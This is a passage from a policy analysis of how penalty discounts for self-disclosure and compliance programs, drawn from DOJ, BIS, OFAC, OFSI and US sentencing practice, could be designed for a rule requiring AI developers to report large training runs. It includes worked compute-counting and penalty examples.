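The two statements can both be true. If 50 of 500 disclosures were serious one year and 90 of 540 the next, serious disclosures would have risen by 80 percent and the total by only 8 percent. The rise in serious disclosures is therefore better evidence on the mix of disclosures than the total is. But a percentage is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, because a rise from 10 to 18 is also 80 percent and could come from a handful of companies.

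It is also unclear how much of the rise the new policy caused. Fiscal 2023 began in October 2022, so about half of it had passed before Axelrod's announcement. The United States had also imposed broad export controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and new limits on chip sales to China. These gave companies many more ways to commit a serious violation and more reason to check for one. The figures could have risen because companies had more violations to report, even if they were no more willing to report them. The figures also don't show whether the number of violations rose or fell.

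The increase in tips may matter more for a compute authority than its size suggests, because each tip raises the chance of detection and gives the company involved a reason to disclose first.

#### A handful of declinations

Declinations in national security cases are too rare to support statistics. The Justice Department's National Security Division announced its second declination under its self-disclosure policy in April 2025, according to *Rare Declinations by DOJ’s National Security Division Demonstrate Potential Benefits* (Weitz, Egal and colleagues, 2025). It announced another that June, which it had decided the previous December. The Bosch declination in 2026 brought the total to at least four.

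Under its old policy, the division's usual reward for disclosure was a non-prosecution agreement, so the small number of declinations doesn't mean that it seldom rewarded disclosure. To judge how reliable the reward was, a company would need to know how many others disclosed and what happened to each. A list of declinations leaves out companies that disclosed and got a worse outcome.

In the first of the 2025 cases, a NASA contractor's employee, whose job included checking buyers, sold software licenses to a Beijing university on the Entity List, knowing that the sales required an export license. The contractor began investigating after NASA asked about the sales, and it disclosed them to prosecutors before it had finished. It paid no disgorgement, but the decision came more than two years after the department announced the employee's guilty plea.

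In the second case, a private equity firm bought a company and then discovered that the company had made illegal exports to Iran and Venezuela. The firm disclosed them promptly and avoided prosecution. The acquired company received a non-prosecution agreement and paid nearly $4 million to settle with OFAC.

A rogue employee caused the violations in one case, the investor inherited them in another, and Bosch maintained in the third that it had made a mistake. In none of them did a company's own executives decide to hide violations, so they give little idea of how the division would treat a developer whose executives chose to hide a training run.

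#### Do companies that disclose pay less?

Prosecutors' written policies allow larger fine reductions for companies that report their own violations. Under the foreign bribery program that the Justice Department began in 2016, a company that disclosed but did not qualify for a declination could get up to 50 percent off the low end of the fine range. A company that had not disclosed could get at most 25 percent off, however well it cooperated.

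Andrews and colleagues describe two settlements from that year that illustrate the rule. General Cable, a wire manufacturer, disclosed that it had made illegal payments in at least five countries and had earned more than $50 million from them. It received the full 50 percent reduction and paid a $20 million penalty. The maximum reduction without disclosure would have left it paying about $30 million. The aircraft maker Embraer cooperated but did not disclose, and it did not fully fix its problems. It received a 20 percent reduction and a criminal penalty of more than $107 million.

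The gap between $20 million and $107 million can't be attributed to disclosure, because the two companies committed different offenses and started from different fine ranges. Studies that compare average penalties have the same problem. If companies mostly disclose minor violations, as they did at EPA, their penalties will be lower even when disclosure earns no discount. If they disclose only violations so serious that discovery seems certain, a real discount might not show up in the averages.

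Settlements also leave out companies that stayed silent, were never caught, and paid nothing. Andrews and colleagues advise companies to consider how likely the government is to miss the misconduct if they don't report it, but they can't learn this by comparing published penalties.

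## Should a compliance program by itself reduce the penalty?

A compliance program should by itself reduce the penalty only if the company can show that the program worked before the violation. A written policy is weak evidence of that, and so is money spent after an authority has opened a case. BIS, OFAC and the Justice Department all consider compliance programs when they resolve cases, but federal judges have almost never lowered a company's fine because of one.

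Credit for a compliance program matters most to a company that did not disclose an error because it had not noticed it. A developer might log its operations carefully, still miscount one run, and first learn of the mistake from BIS. It could not then claim credit for voluntary self-disclosure, but it could show that it had tried to count correctly.

Giving credit for a compliance program that existed before the violation gives every company a reason to build one now. A program built after a violation may prevent the next one, but giving it full credit lets companies put off the expense until an authority catches them. An authority can avoid rewarding this delay by reserving the discount for programs that existed before the violation and making later programs a condition of settlement.

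### Three points off the culpability score

The most exact formula for crediting an existing program comes from criminal sentencing. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a judge starts with a base fine equal to the greatest of three amounts: the company's gain from the crime, the loss it caused recklessly or intentionally, and a figure between $8,500 and $150 million that depends on the offense. The judge then multiplies the base fine by a range that depends on the company's culpability score.

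Every company starts with five points. The judge adds up to five if managers took part in the crime or tolerated it, and more for past offenses, violating a court order or obstructing justice. An effective compliance program in place at the time of the crime takes off three points. Accepting responsibility takes off one, or two if the company also cooperated fully, or five if it reported the crime promptly as well.

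For a company with no added points and a base fine of $20 million, the results are:

| What the company did | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns credit | 5 | $20 million to $40 million |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility | 3 | $12 million to $24 million |
| Had an effective program | 2 | $8 million to $16 million |
| Had an effective program, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $1 million to $4 million |
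| Reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $1 million to $4 million |
| Did all of these | −3 | $1 million to $4 million |

A compliance program alone cuts the fine by 60 percent. If a company with a program also cooperates, it faces the same range as a company that reported itself, even if it never did so. A company that reports itself gains nothing more from its program, because the range stops falling at zero.

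If compute reporting copied this formula, a developer with a good program would lose little by waiting for BIS to find its miscount. The guidelines guard against this by taking away the three points if a company unreasonably delays reporting an offense it knows about. The company also normally loses them if a senior executive took part in the offense, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. It can then keep them only if the program caught the offense before outsiders did, the company reported it promptly, and the program's managers were uninvolved and reported directly to the board. A developer would therefore rarely keep the points if its chief executive ordered staff to hide a run, but it might if its engineers used the wrong formula to count compute.

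The guidelines use the score only for listed kinds of offenses, such as fraud and bribery. The list leaves out export-control crimes, so the score would not apply to every crime connected with compute reporting. It would probably apply to knowingly reporting a false figure, because judges generally sentence false statements to the government under the fraud guideline.

### Eleven companies in 30 years

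*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) counts 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal 1992 and fiscal 2021. Eleven received the reduction for an effective compliance program. Judges calculated a culpability score for only about 2,250 of the organizations, but even among those, the 11 make up 0.5 percent. In fiscal 2025, judges found an effective program at one of the 36 organizations they scored, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*.

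A company can't infer from these numbers that a program is worthless. Almost 90 percent of the sentenced organizations had no program, and 70 percent had fewer than 50 employees. Prosecutors have also weighed compliance programs in charging decisions since 1999, so companies with the best programs may never be sentenced.

The Sentencing Commission's data are no better evidence that programs prevent crime. Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective program may contribute to prosecutions. But small firms seldom have formal programs whether or not they break the law, and the data include no comparison group of firms that were not prosecuted.

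The 11 successful cases offer little guidance to an AI developer. Six of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and none had reported its own offense. The court records did not describe the programs in enough detail to show why judges considered them effective. Since fiscal 2000, courts have required about a fifth of sentenced organizations to adopt a program, far more than they have rewarded for having one.

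### What the authorities look for

Prosecutors use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which has three main questions: whether the program is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. They judge the program as it stood when the offense occurred and again when they decide whether to bring charges.

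The guidance includes many concrete questions, though it is not a checklist. Prosecutors may ask whether earlier audits covered the area where the misconduct occurred, what warnings the company missed, and whether executives lost pay over the misconduct. A violation does not prove that the program failed. If the program found the misconduct in time for the company to fix and report it, prosecutors should treat that as a strong sign that the program was working. A miscount that went unnoticed for a year at a company with sensible controls is harder to judge.

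Under the 2025 corporate enforcement policy, a compliance program built after a violation counts as part of fixing the problem. The Department of Justice looks at the program's budget, the expertise and independence of its staff, and whether the company has tested it. The program helps a company qualify for a declination, but the company must also disclose the violation.

In the newest guidance, announced on December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) explains how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which it now calls Super Intelligence. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes the central test as whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people decided and what the system did. The guidance creates no new legal duties, and *DOJ issues guidance on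 corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department does not intend to become a "general regulator" of AI. An authority enforcing a compute reporting rule could still borrow the test and ask whether a developer can reconstruct how it arrived at a reported total, which a developer that kept only the total could not do.

#### OFAC's five components

In its 2019 framework, OFAC expects a sanctions program to have management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. The people who test the program must be independent of the activities they check.

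An effective program in place at the time of a violation can lower the penalty directly. It can also help persuade OFAC that the case was not egregious, which may lower the penalty more because the base penalty depends heavily on that classification. A company can earn further mitigation for remedial steps, but the framework doesn't assign percentages to any of these factors.

OFAC does not require companies to have a formal program, though it has frequently treated the lack of one as an aggravating factor. It also follows up on programs that companies promise in settlements, and in several early cases it required the company to certify every year for five years that it was keeping its commitments, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2019). Annual certification makes it riskier for a company to build a program for the settlement and then neglect it.

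#### Compliance spending at BIS

Under BIS's 2024 rule, a company can no longer offset a fine with what it spends on internal compliance, according to WTTL's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified*. For comparison, the newsletter cites State Department settlements that let Boeing put $24 million toward compliance and the defense contractor RTX $100 million. Matthew Axelrod, who led export enforcement at BIS, said the agency did not believe in sentencing companies to compliance.

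Suppose a developer owes a $20 million fine and may spend $8 million of it on a system for counting compute. If a law-abiding rival has already bought the same system, the developer pays only $12 million more than the rival. The offset in effect refunds part of the fine to pay for something the developer should have bought anyway.

BIS can still consider what a company did to fix its problems, as it did with Bosch, which hired dozens of compliance staff. But officials now judge the remediation as a whole and do not deduct its cost from the fine.

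### How a developer would count

A useful program for compute reporting would consist mostly of measurement. It would start with the software that assigns chips to training jobs, which can record how many chips worked on each job and for how long. The company would store these records where staff could not quietly change them and convert chip time into operations:

operations = chips × maximum speed × utilization × time

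Utilization is the chips' actual speed as a share of their maximum speed. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent utilization. Together they perform

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second

At that speed, the run reaches 10^26 operations after 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

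Now suppose the staff who prepare the reports use a utilization figure of 30 percent. They expect the run to cross the threshold on day 193, but it ends on day 150, so they record about 7.8 × 10^25 operations and file nothing. The correct total is about 1.04 × 10^26. The chip records and dates were right, and nobody meant to hide anything, but the company has failed to report a covered training run.

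The wrong figure could come from a reasonable method. To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and compute them again later. If the chips repeat all of this work, a training step that would take three units of computation takes about four. The same run can therefore have a utilization of 30 percent if the repeated work is left out and 40 percent if it is counted. Casper and colleagues would count every operation the hardware performs, whereas the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving out the repeated work. An engineer who followed the Forum's advice under a rule that counted everything would wrongly use 30 percent instead of 40.

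#### An alert below the threshold

An automatic alert at 70 percent of the threshold would have given the company time to catch the error. Even with the wrong utilization figure, the alert would have come on day 135, ten days before the run crossed the threshold. Staff could then have measured utilization directly on the chips. An alert at 80 percent would have come on day 154, after the run had ended. In general, an alert at 70 percent protects against an undercount of up to 30 percent.

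An alert during training would still be too late for a rule like the 2024 proposal, which would have required companies to report runs planned for the next six months. The developer would also need to forecast each run's total compute before training began, using the number of chips and the schedule.

#### Linked runs

The program also has to add up runs that contribute to the same model. If pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 operations, generating synthetic data takes 1.2 × 10^25 and fine-tuning takes 10^25, the total is 1.02 × 10^26. Each stage is below the threshold by itself, and separate teams may run the stages.

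Casper and colleagues use the Chinese developer DeepSeek to show how much a narrow count can omit. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but that figure excluded the cost of training R1, the more powerful model from which V3 had learned. A counting system would need to record which models helped train which others, and it would miss any link that staff failed to enter.

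Some figures will be estimates, for example when a developer uses another company's model and can't see how much compute it consumed. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates and suggest that regulators publish acceptable margins of error. A 5 percent margin would not have excused the miscount above, which was 25 percent too low.

#### Signatures and bills

Before each quarterly deadline, a named officer would review the total, the estimates and anything left out, and sign the report. The officer might not spot a wrong utilization figure, but would have good reason to ask where it came from.

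Staff would also compare the chip records with bills from cloud providers. Over 145 days, 20,000 chips running around the clock accumulate 69.6 million chip-hours. If the company's records show that total but the provider billed for 80 million, someone has to explain the other 10.4 million. This check can expose a forgotten job or a deliberately omitted run, but not a wrong utilization figure, because the bill doesn't depend on how much of each chip's capacity is used. A developer with its own data center would have to use electricity records and chip inventories instead.

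### Real controls and cosmetic ones

The main argument for credit is that these controls catch errors no inspector would see. An inspector visiting the data center could confirm that 20,000 chips were running, but could not tell that an engineer had typed 30 into a spreadsheet instead of 40. Polite, a former head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, defended giving "significant credit" to companies whose controls detect and prevent misconduct.

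One objection is that a company already has to count its compute correctly, so the authority shouldn't reward it for doing so. Under Arlen and Kraakman's analysis, this objection holds for controls that prevent violations but not for controls that uncover past ones, because a company has little reason to adopt those without credit.

The credit is also small compared with the cost of a program. Suppose a counting system costs $2 million a year, and without it the company would expect to pay one $20 million penalty every ten years. If the system prevented that violation, it would save an average of $2 million a year, just enough to cover its cost. If it didn't, a 25 percent credit would reduce the penalty by $5 million, or an average of $500,000 a year, so a company that built the system only for the credit would lose money.

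The more serious objection is that companies may build programs for show. Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) found little evidence that internal compliance structures deter misconduct, and argued that they may largely be window dressing that gives companies legitimacy and reduces their liability. If she is right, credit for programs weakens deterrence and encourages companies to spend money on procedures that don't work.

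Some evidence supports her. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) compared companies' ethics programs, including codes and training, with their records of workplace-safety violations and found that the programs did not reduce violations. This kind of comparison can't settle the matter, because a company with a dangerous business or a bad record may have more reason to adopt a program. But the finding does put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to reward programs merely for existing.

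A compute-counting program is easier to check than an ethics course because it produces a number that another engineer can recalculate from the same records. If the records are complete, a mismatch between the two totals will reveal a cosmetic program.

That reply is weaker when a company intends to deceive. Managers could log every ordinary run perfectly while training one secret model on chips outside the system. BIS might then trust those records and have a harder time finding the secret run. It could deny credit when senior managers took part, as the sentencing guidelines normally do, but that helps only after someone has found the run. It would also have to keep checking companies with good programs.

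### Testing the program before giving credit

An official who evaluates a compliance program after a violation is judging a system that has just failed. The company will present it as a sound program that failed once, and the official may have no record of how well it worked earlier. An independent audit done before the violation would provide that record.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers nationwide to undergo an annual independent compliance audit, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization, which could see unredacted records at any time.

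These audits would not automatically test a compute count. The FRONTIER Act focuses on each developer's safety framework, which must cover matters such as catastrophic risk, the security of model weights and incident response. In the summary, compute is a threshold for coverage, not something the framework has to measure. The new under secretary for AI security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and might be able to include compute records, but the bill describes that rulemaking power narrowly. A compute reporting rule could avoid the problem by specifying its own audit.

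The auditor's work would be manageable, because few training runs come close to 10^26 operations. An auditor could recount every run above half the threshold from the original chip records, measure utilization independently and check that alerts reached the responsible officer. To look for hidden runs, the auditor would need to list all the chips the company owned or rented and find out what each group was used for, because the company could have left runs off its own list.

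A good audit result would show only that the system worked on the date of the audit. If a developer passed in January and changed its chips or training software in March, its old utilization figure might be wrong by April. To keep its claim to credit, it would have to measure utilization again after each major change. If an auditor warned the developer about its utilization figure and the developer ignored the warning, a later miscount would look much less like an honest mistake.

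Tying a discount to the audit would give the company another reason to choose a lenient auditor. The FRONTIER Act would address some of this pressure by licensing the verification organizations, prohibiting material misrepresentations in their reports and having the Government Accountability Office report each year on their independence from the AI industry. BIS could add its own check by recounting a few runs that an auditor had already approved.

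## What would a workable credit schedule for compute reporting look like?

A workable schedule would give companies a few weeks to correct honest errors without penalty, shrink the discount for a company that knowingly waits to disclose, and take back whatever a company gained by hiding a run. It would also need a larger base penalty than most AI laws provide, because a company won't disclose a violation to earn a discount on a fine it can ignore. The dollar amounts below are illustrative except where a law or policy sets them.

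### Choosing a base penalty

BIS and OFAC usually start their penalty calculations from the value of a transaction, but a missing report has no transaction value. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), OFAC's British counterpart, can fine a company up to £1 million or half the value of the funds involved, whichever is greater. If nobody can estimate a value, the limit is £1 million, according to OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (2026).

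A $1 million maximum penalty would hardly matter to a frontier developer. Suppose a training run costs $300 million and lasts 100 days. Halving the maximum penalty in exchange for self-disclosure would save the company $500,000, which is what it spends on four hours of training. Its lawyers could easily charge more than that to prepare the disclosure.

The table compares four possible base penalties for a company that earns $10 billion a year and knowingly reports this run 60 days late.

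| Base | Illustrative rate | Base penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $1 million | $1 million | Costs the same for one day or a year |
| Daily sum | $1 million a day | $60 million | Can keep growing while nobody knows of an error |
| Share of training cost | 5 percent | $15 million | Ignores how long the company waited |
| Share of revenue | 1 percent | $100 million | Has little to do with the run |

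A fixed sum is the easiest to administer, and it suits late paperwork. In February 2026, OFSI introduced fixed penalties of £5,000 and £10,000 for failures to report or to answer its questions, and for some license breaches. A company's first two reporting failures will usually bring only a private warning letter. Some companies and trade groups doubted that such small fines would deter anyone, according to OFSI's summary of consultation responses (2026).

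A penalty set as a share of revenue puts similar pressure on large and small companies, which is probably why the EU uses one. OFSI considered this approach too, but kept its existing model after critics replied that the penalty could lose its connection to the scale of the breach. In AI, a revenue-based penalty can be too low or too high. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company with $1 billion in AI spending can count as a large developer with little more than $50 million in revenue over three years. One percent of its average annual revenue would be about $170,000. A technology company with $300 billion in annual revenue, mostly from advertising, would owe $3 billion for the same lapse.

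The cost of the training run is the closest substitute for a transaction value, because it rises with the size of the unreported run. Companies could dispute which costs to include, but BIS could avoid most of those disputes by multiplying the run's chip-hours by a standard rental price. At $3 an hour, 100 million chip-hours would come to $300 million, regardless of the costs the company recorded.

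A daily penalty does the most to discourage delay, but it should start only when someone responsible for the reports learns of the problem or ignores a clear warning about it. If it started at the missed deadline, an honest miscount that nobody noticed for 200 days would carry a base penalty of $200 million, more than three times the penalty for deliberately hiding the run for 60 days. Starting the count later means that an error the company never noticed would carry no penalty, so the schedule also needs a minimum penalty.

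These two measures can be combined:

base penalty = 5 percent of training cost, or $1 million for each day after the company knew, whichever is greater

For the $300 million run, the base penalty would be $15 million for a miscount that the company never noticed and $60 million for a knowing delay of 60 days.

### Time to correct an honest error

A company that finds it miscounted the compute for an earlier run should have perhaps 30 days to correct the figure without paying a penalty, so that it has no reason to keep quiet about the error.

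Companies would still have reason to be careful if corrections were free, because the window would help only a company that found its error before BIS did. Every other company would face the $15 million minimum. The more serious concern is that a company caught hiding a run would call it a miscount. To test that claim, BIS could require the original calculation, the chip records behind it and the message in which someone first noticed the problem. It could also refuse the window to a company that repeated an error BIS had already corrected.

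Thirty days may be too short to recount the compute used in a complicated run. OFSI expects a company that doesn't yet have all the facts to make an early, partial disclosure and give a timeline for the rest. A compute authority could stop counting the days when it received such a notice, so to meet the deadline a company would need only enough evidence to suspect an error.

Some honest errors will come from careless record-keeping. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prefers penalties other than fines for low-value export violations with few aggravating factors, so that the company works on improving its compliance program. BIS could similarly waive the fine for a developer with poor records if the developer adopts a new system for counting compute and undergoes an outside audit.

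### A discount that shrinks with delay

For a company that knew it owed a report, the discount could start at 80 percent and fall by half a percentage point a day until it reaches 20 percent. It would be 75 percent on day 10 and 50 percent on day 60. A gradual decline works better than large steps, because a company that has just missed one deadline has little reason to hurry before the next.

In the earlier example, each day of secrecy was worth about $667,000 to the developer. From about day 47, the shrinking discount would make another day of silence cost more than that.

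That is still too late to stop the plan. On day 60 the developer would pay $30 million, the same as if the penalty were simply halved, and keep $10 million of the $40 million it gained. A company that knowingly withheld a report should therefore also have to give up its gain, even though BIS would have to estimate it.

The argument against a shrinking discount is that it offers the least to companies that have been silent the longest, whose runs BIS may know nothing about. The 20 percent minimum is a compromise that gives a company with an old violation some reason to confess, though probably not enough if it thinks BIS will never find out.

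### False reports and knowing silence

Knowingly reporting a false figure is worse than omitting one because BIS may rely on the false figure. In its consultation, OFSI (2025) proposed a £10,000 penalty for recklessly giving it false information. It would consider a much higher penalty or a criminal referral for a company that did so knowingly.

If a company that filed a false figure could earn no credit for correcting it, the company would have little reason to do so. The schedule could deny it the ordinary discount but reduce its penalty by at most 25 percent if it confessed and cooperated fully. If BIS discovered a knowingly false report before the company confessed, the company would get no reduction.

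The penalty should also rise by half if BIS finds a violation that the company knew about but didn't disclose. BIS already treats such nondisclosure as an aggravating factor in export cases. It received nearly 30 percent more significant disclosures in the year after it began announcing its new enforcement policies than in the year before, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024). It is unclear how much of that increase came from penalizing nondisclosure, which was only one of several changes and came later than some of the others.

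The increase works only if the base penalty is below the statutory maximum. If both were $1 million a day, BIS could add nothing. The maximum would have to be at least $1.5 million a day to allow the full increase. OFSI leaves some room for increases by setting its starting penalty in most cases at no more than 75 percent of the maximum.

BIS would also have to prove what the company knew. Under the formula above, a developer that found a miscount and hid it for a year would face a base penalty of $365 million if BIS could prove the date of discovery, but only $15 million if BIS couldn't prove that anyone had noticed. The best witnesses would be the engineers. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry 2024) urged BIS to set up a confidential channel for workers at the companies its 2024 proposal would have covered, partly in case a company's report was intentionally misleading.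 Managers couldn't be sure that no one had used the channel, so they would have a reason to disclose early.

### What Britain changed in 2026

OFSI used to take up to 50 percent off a penalty for voluntary disclosure in a serious case and up to 30 percent in the most serious ones. Since February 2026 it has offered three separate discounts:

- up to 30 percent for disclosure and cooperation
- up to 20 percent for an early account, a full factual report on the case that the company prepares itself, usually within six months
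- 20 percent for settling within 30 business days and giving up the right to appeal

OFSI adds the discounts together, so they can total 70 percent. It had first planned to apply the settlement discount to the penalty left after the disclosure discount, which would have made the two worth a combined 44 percent. After companies asked for stronger incentives, it added the two instead, making them worth 50 percent.

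The consultation included an example with a starting penalty of £560,000. A company that earned only the full discount for disclosure and cooperation would now pay £392,000. If it also settled, it would pay £280,000, and if it provided a full early account as well, it would pay £168,000. Disclosure alone could once reduce the penalty by 50 percent, to £280,000, but a company now also has to settle or provide a full early account to get that discount. OFSI raised its usual starting penalties at the same time, so some companies may pay more even with the same total discount.

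OFSI gave two main reasons for the change. A 50% discount could leave the penalty too low when a company had behaved particularly badly, and a company could receive it in full even if it later obstructed the investigation. Many respondents warned that a smaller discount would discourage self-reporting, and several wanted to keep the old one. OFSI decided to prioritize deterrence. Mondaq's *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance and Enforcement Update* warns that tougher penalties could backfire, because OFSI's recent cases have depended on companies reporting themselves.

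The incentive to disclose depends on the discounts a company can still get if it stays silent and OFSI catches it. Suppose that company gets 10 percent off for cooperation and 20 percent for settling, so it pays 70 percent of the starting penalty. A company that discloses and settles pays 50 percent, so disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of detection is at least 71 percent. If it also gives a full early account, it pays 30 percent, and the threshold falls to 43 percent. OFSI is unlikely to let a company use the early account scheme if it knowingly failed to report a breach, so in practice part of that discount also rewards disclosure.

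The British approach also avoids two problems that compute reporting would have if it copied American policies. A company can earn the disclosure discount even when the law already required it to report its own breach. It also doesn't automatically lose the discount if someone else reports first, so a developer using rented chips could still qualify after its cloud provider has reported.

### A fixed discount or a range

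OFSI offers a disclosure discount of up to 30 percent, and officials decide how much of it a company has earned. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its percentages for mitigating factors in 2024, arguing that no set of ranges could cover every combination of facts.

Compute reporting involves fewer kinds of violation than export control, so its credit schedule could be more exact. The discount for promptness can be fixed because it depends on counting days, but the discount for cooperation works better as a range because BIS has to judge the quality of that cooperation. A company could then work out most of its penalty before coming forward, and BIS could still give a smaller cooperation discount to a company that answered questions slowly.

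### Statute or guidance

Congress would have to set the maximum penalty, and only Congress could stop states from bringing their own cases. The discounts could go in regulations or guidance, which BIS could revise as it got better at finding violations. BIS did roughly this with export disclosures, announcing its policies in memoranda from 2022 and turning them into regulations in 2024.

OFSI considered writing its fixed reporting penalties into legislation. That might have given companies more legal certainty, but it would have taken longer and left less room to adjust a penalty to the facts. Most respondents preferred guidance, and OFSI chose it.

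A disadvantage of guidance is that an authority can change it after a company has disclosed a breach. OFSI normally applies the guidance in force when it first formally decides whether to take enforcement action. A company that disclosed a serious breach in the autumn of 2025 might have expected a discount of up to 50 percent. If OFSI had not made that decision by February 9, 2026, the company could get at most 30 percent for disclosure and cooperation. A compute authority could prevent this by promising to apply the discounts in force on the day the company first notified it.

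### Who sees the disclosure, and who is bound by it

A developer may worry more about a leak than about the penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Department would have to limit access to a company's incident reports to staff with a specific need to know, but state attorneys general could also opt in to receive them. The annual report to Congress would contain only anonymous, combined information. Even that might not protect a compute report, because with at most 15 companies under the rule, an anonymous entry about an unusually large run might identify its owner.

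Companies asked OFSI for confidentiality more often than for any other extra incentive. OFSI refused to keep the names in settlements secret, because naming companies helps deter others. A compute authority could publish the company's name, the type of violation and the penalty, but keep the size and purpose of the run secret. It could keep corrections made within the 30-day window entirely private, as OFSI does with its warning letters.

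Credit from BIS would be worth much less if prosecutors or states could still punish the same lapse. The Justice Department may credit some disclosures made to other agencies (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, 2026), but a company can't count on it. A simple remedy would be to treat a disclosure to BIS as if it were made to prosecutors and states on the same day. Each would still decide its own case, but none could deny credit because the company had disclosed only to BIS.

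A stronger rule would make BIS's decision final for every authority. That seems reasonable for an honest error, where there is no crime to prosecute and a state penalty would defeat the purpose of the correction window. It is harder to defend for a hidden run, because a regulator that wanted to close the case quickly could protect the company from prosecution. There, each authority could instead subtract from its own penalty what the company had already paid the others, as BIS and the Justice Department did with Bosch.

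The July FRONTIER Act blocks state suits only while a federal suit is pending, and a paused state suit resumes if the federal one ends without a binding resolution on the merits. If a compute reporting rule copied that text, a company that reported its own violation would probably be safer if the Justice Department sued and settled for a reduced sum than if the department declined to sue and left states free to do so.

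### Three companies under three schedules

Suppose three companies each failed to report a $300 million training run, and each disclosed the violation before BIS learned of it.

Company A miscounts its operations and files nothing. Months later an engineer finds the error, and the company reports it within 10 days. It gained nothing from the mistake, and its base penalty is the $15 million minimum.

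Company B knows a report is due but holds it back for 60 days to protect a product launch. The secrecy is worth $40 million, and the base penalty is $60 million.

Company C files a false figure. On day 150 an engineer complains to the compliance office, and on day 180 the company confesses. The deception was worth $60 million, and the base penalty is $180 million.

The flat schedule halves each base penalty. The second schedule is the Justice Department's policy as a civil authority might adopt it. A company with no aggravating circumstances gives up its gain and pays no fine, while a company that narrowly fails to qualify also gives up its gain but pays a fine reduced by 50 to 75 percent. The graduated schedule has the correction window, the shrinking discount, repayment of gains and the special rule for false reports.

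| Company | Gain from the violation | Flat half price | Justice Department style | Graduated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest miscount | $0 | $7.5 million | $0 | $0 |
| B, 60-day delay | $40 million | $30 million | $40 million | $70 million |
| C, false figure | $60 million | $90 million | $60 million, or $105 million to $150 million | $195 million |

The flat schedule is hard on A and generous to B. A pays $7.5 million for a mistake it found and reported quickly, and B comes out $10 million ahead. C gets the largest discount in dollars, saving $90 million.

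A does well under the Justice Department's approach, but B only breaks even. If the authority valued the secrecy at $25 million instead of $40 million, B would keep $15 million. C's payment depends mostly on whether officials consider the false figure an aggravating circumstance. If they don't, C pays $60 million, less than under the flat schedule, and its 30-day response to the complaint is well within the 120 days the policy allows. If they do, C could pay up to $150 million.

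Under the graduated schedule, B pays half of its $60 million base penalty and gives up its $40 million gain, so the delay leaves it $30 million worse off. B still has a reason to confess, because confessing costs it $70 million and getting caught would cost it $130 million, even if the daily count stopped on day 60. The $130 million consists of the $40 million gain and a penalty raised by half, to $90 million, for staying silent. Confessing is therefore cheaper if the chance of detection is at least 54 percent. Without the increase for silence, the chance would have to be at least 70 percent.

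The graduated schedule is most likely to be unfair to a company that is honest but slow. If A had taken 40 days to recount and had sent no preliminary notice, it would have missed the correction window and owed $16 million, a little less than the $20 million it would owe under a flat 50 percent reduction. If BIS wrongly decided that A had known about the run all along, the daily count would start months earlier and the penalty could be far larger. A would need dated records to prove that it had not known.

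The graduated schedule also gives C less reason to confess. C would pay $195 million if it came forward and $330 million if BIS caught it, so confessing would save it money only if the chance of detection was at least 59 percent. C might well think the chance was that high after an engineer had complained, but probably not before. BIS would therefore have to rely on employees and audits to expose most false figures.
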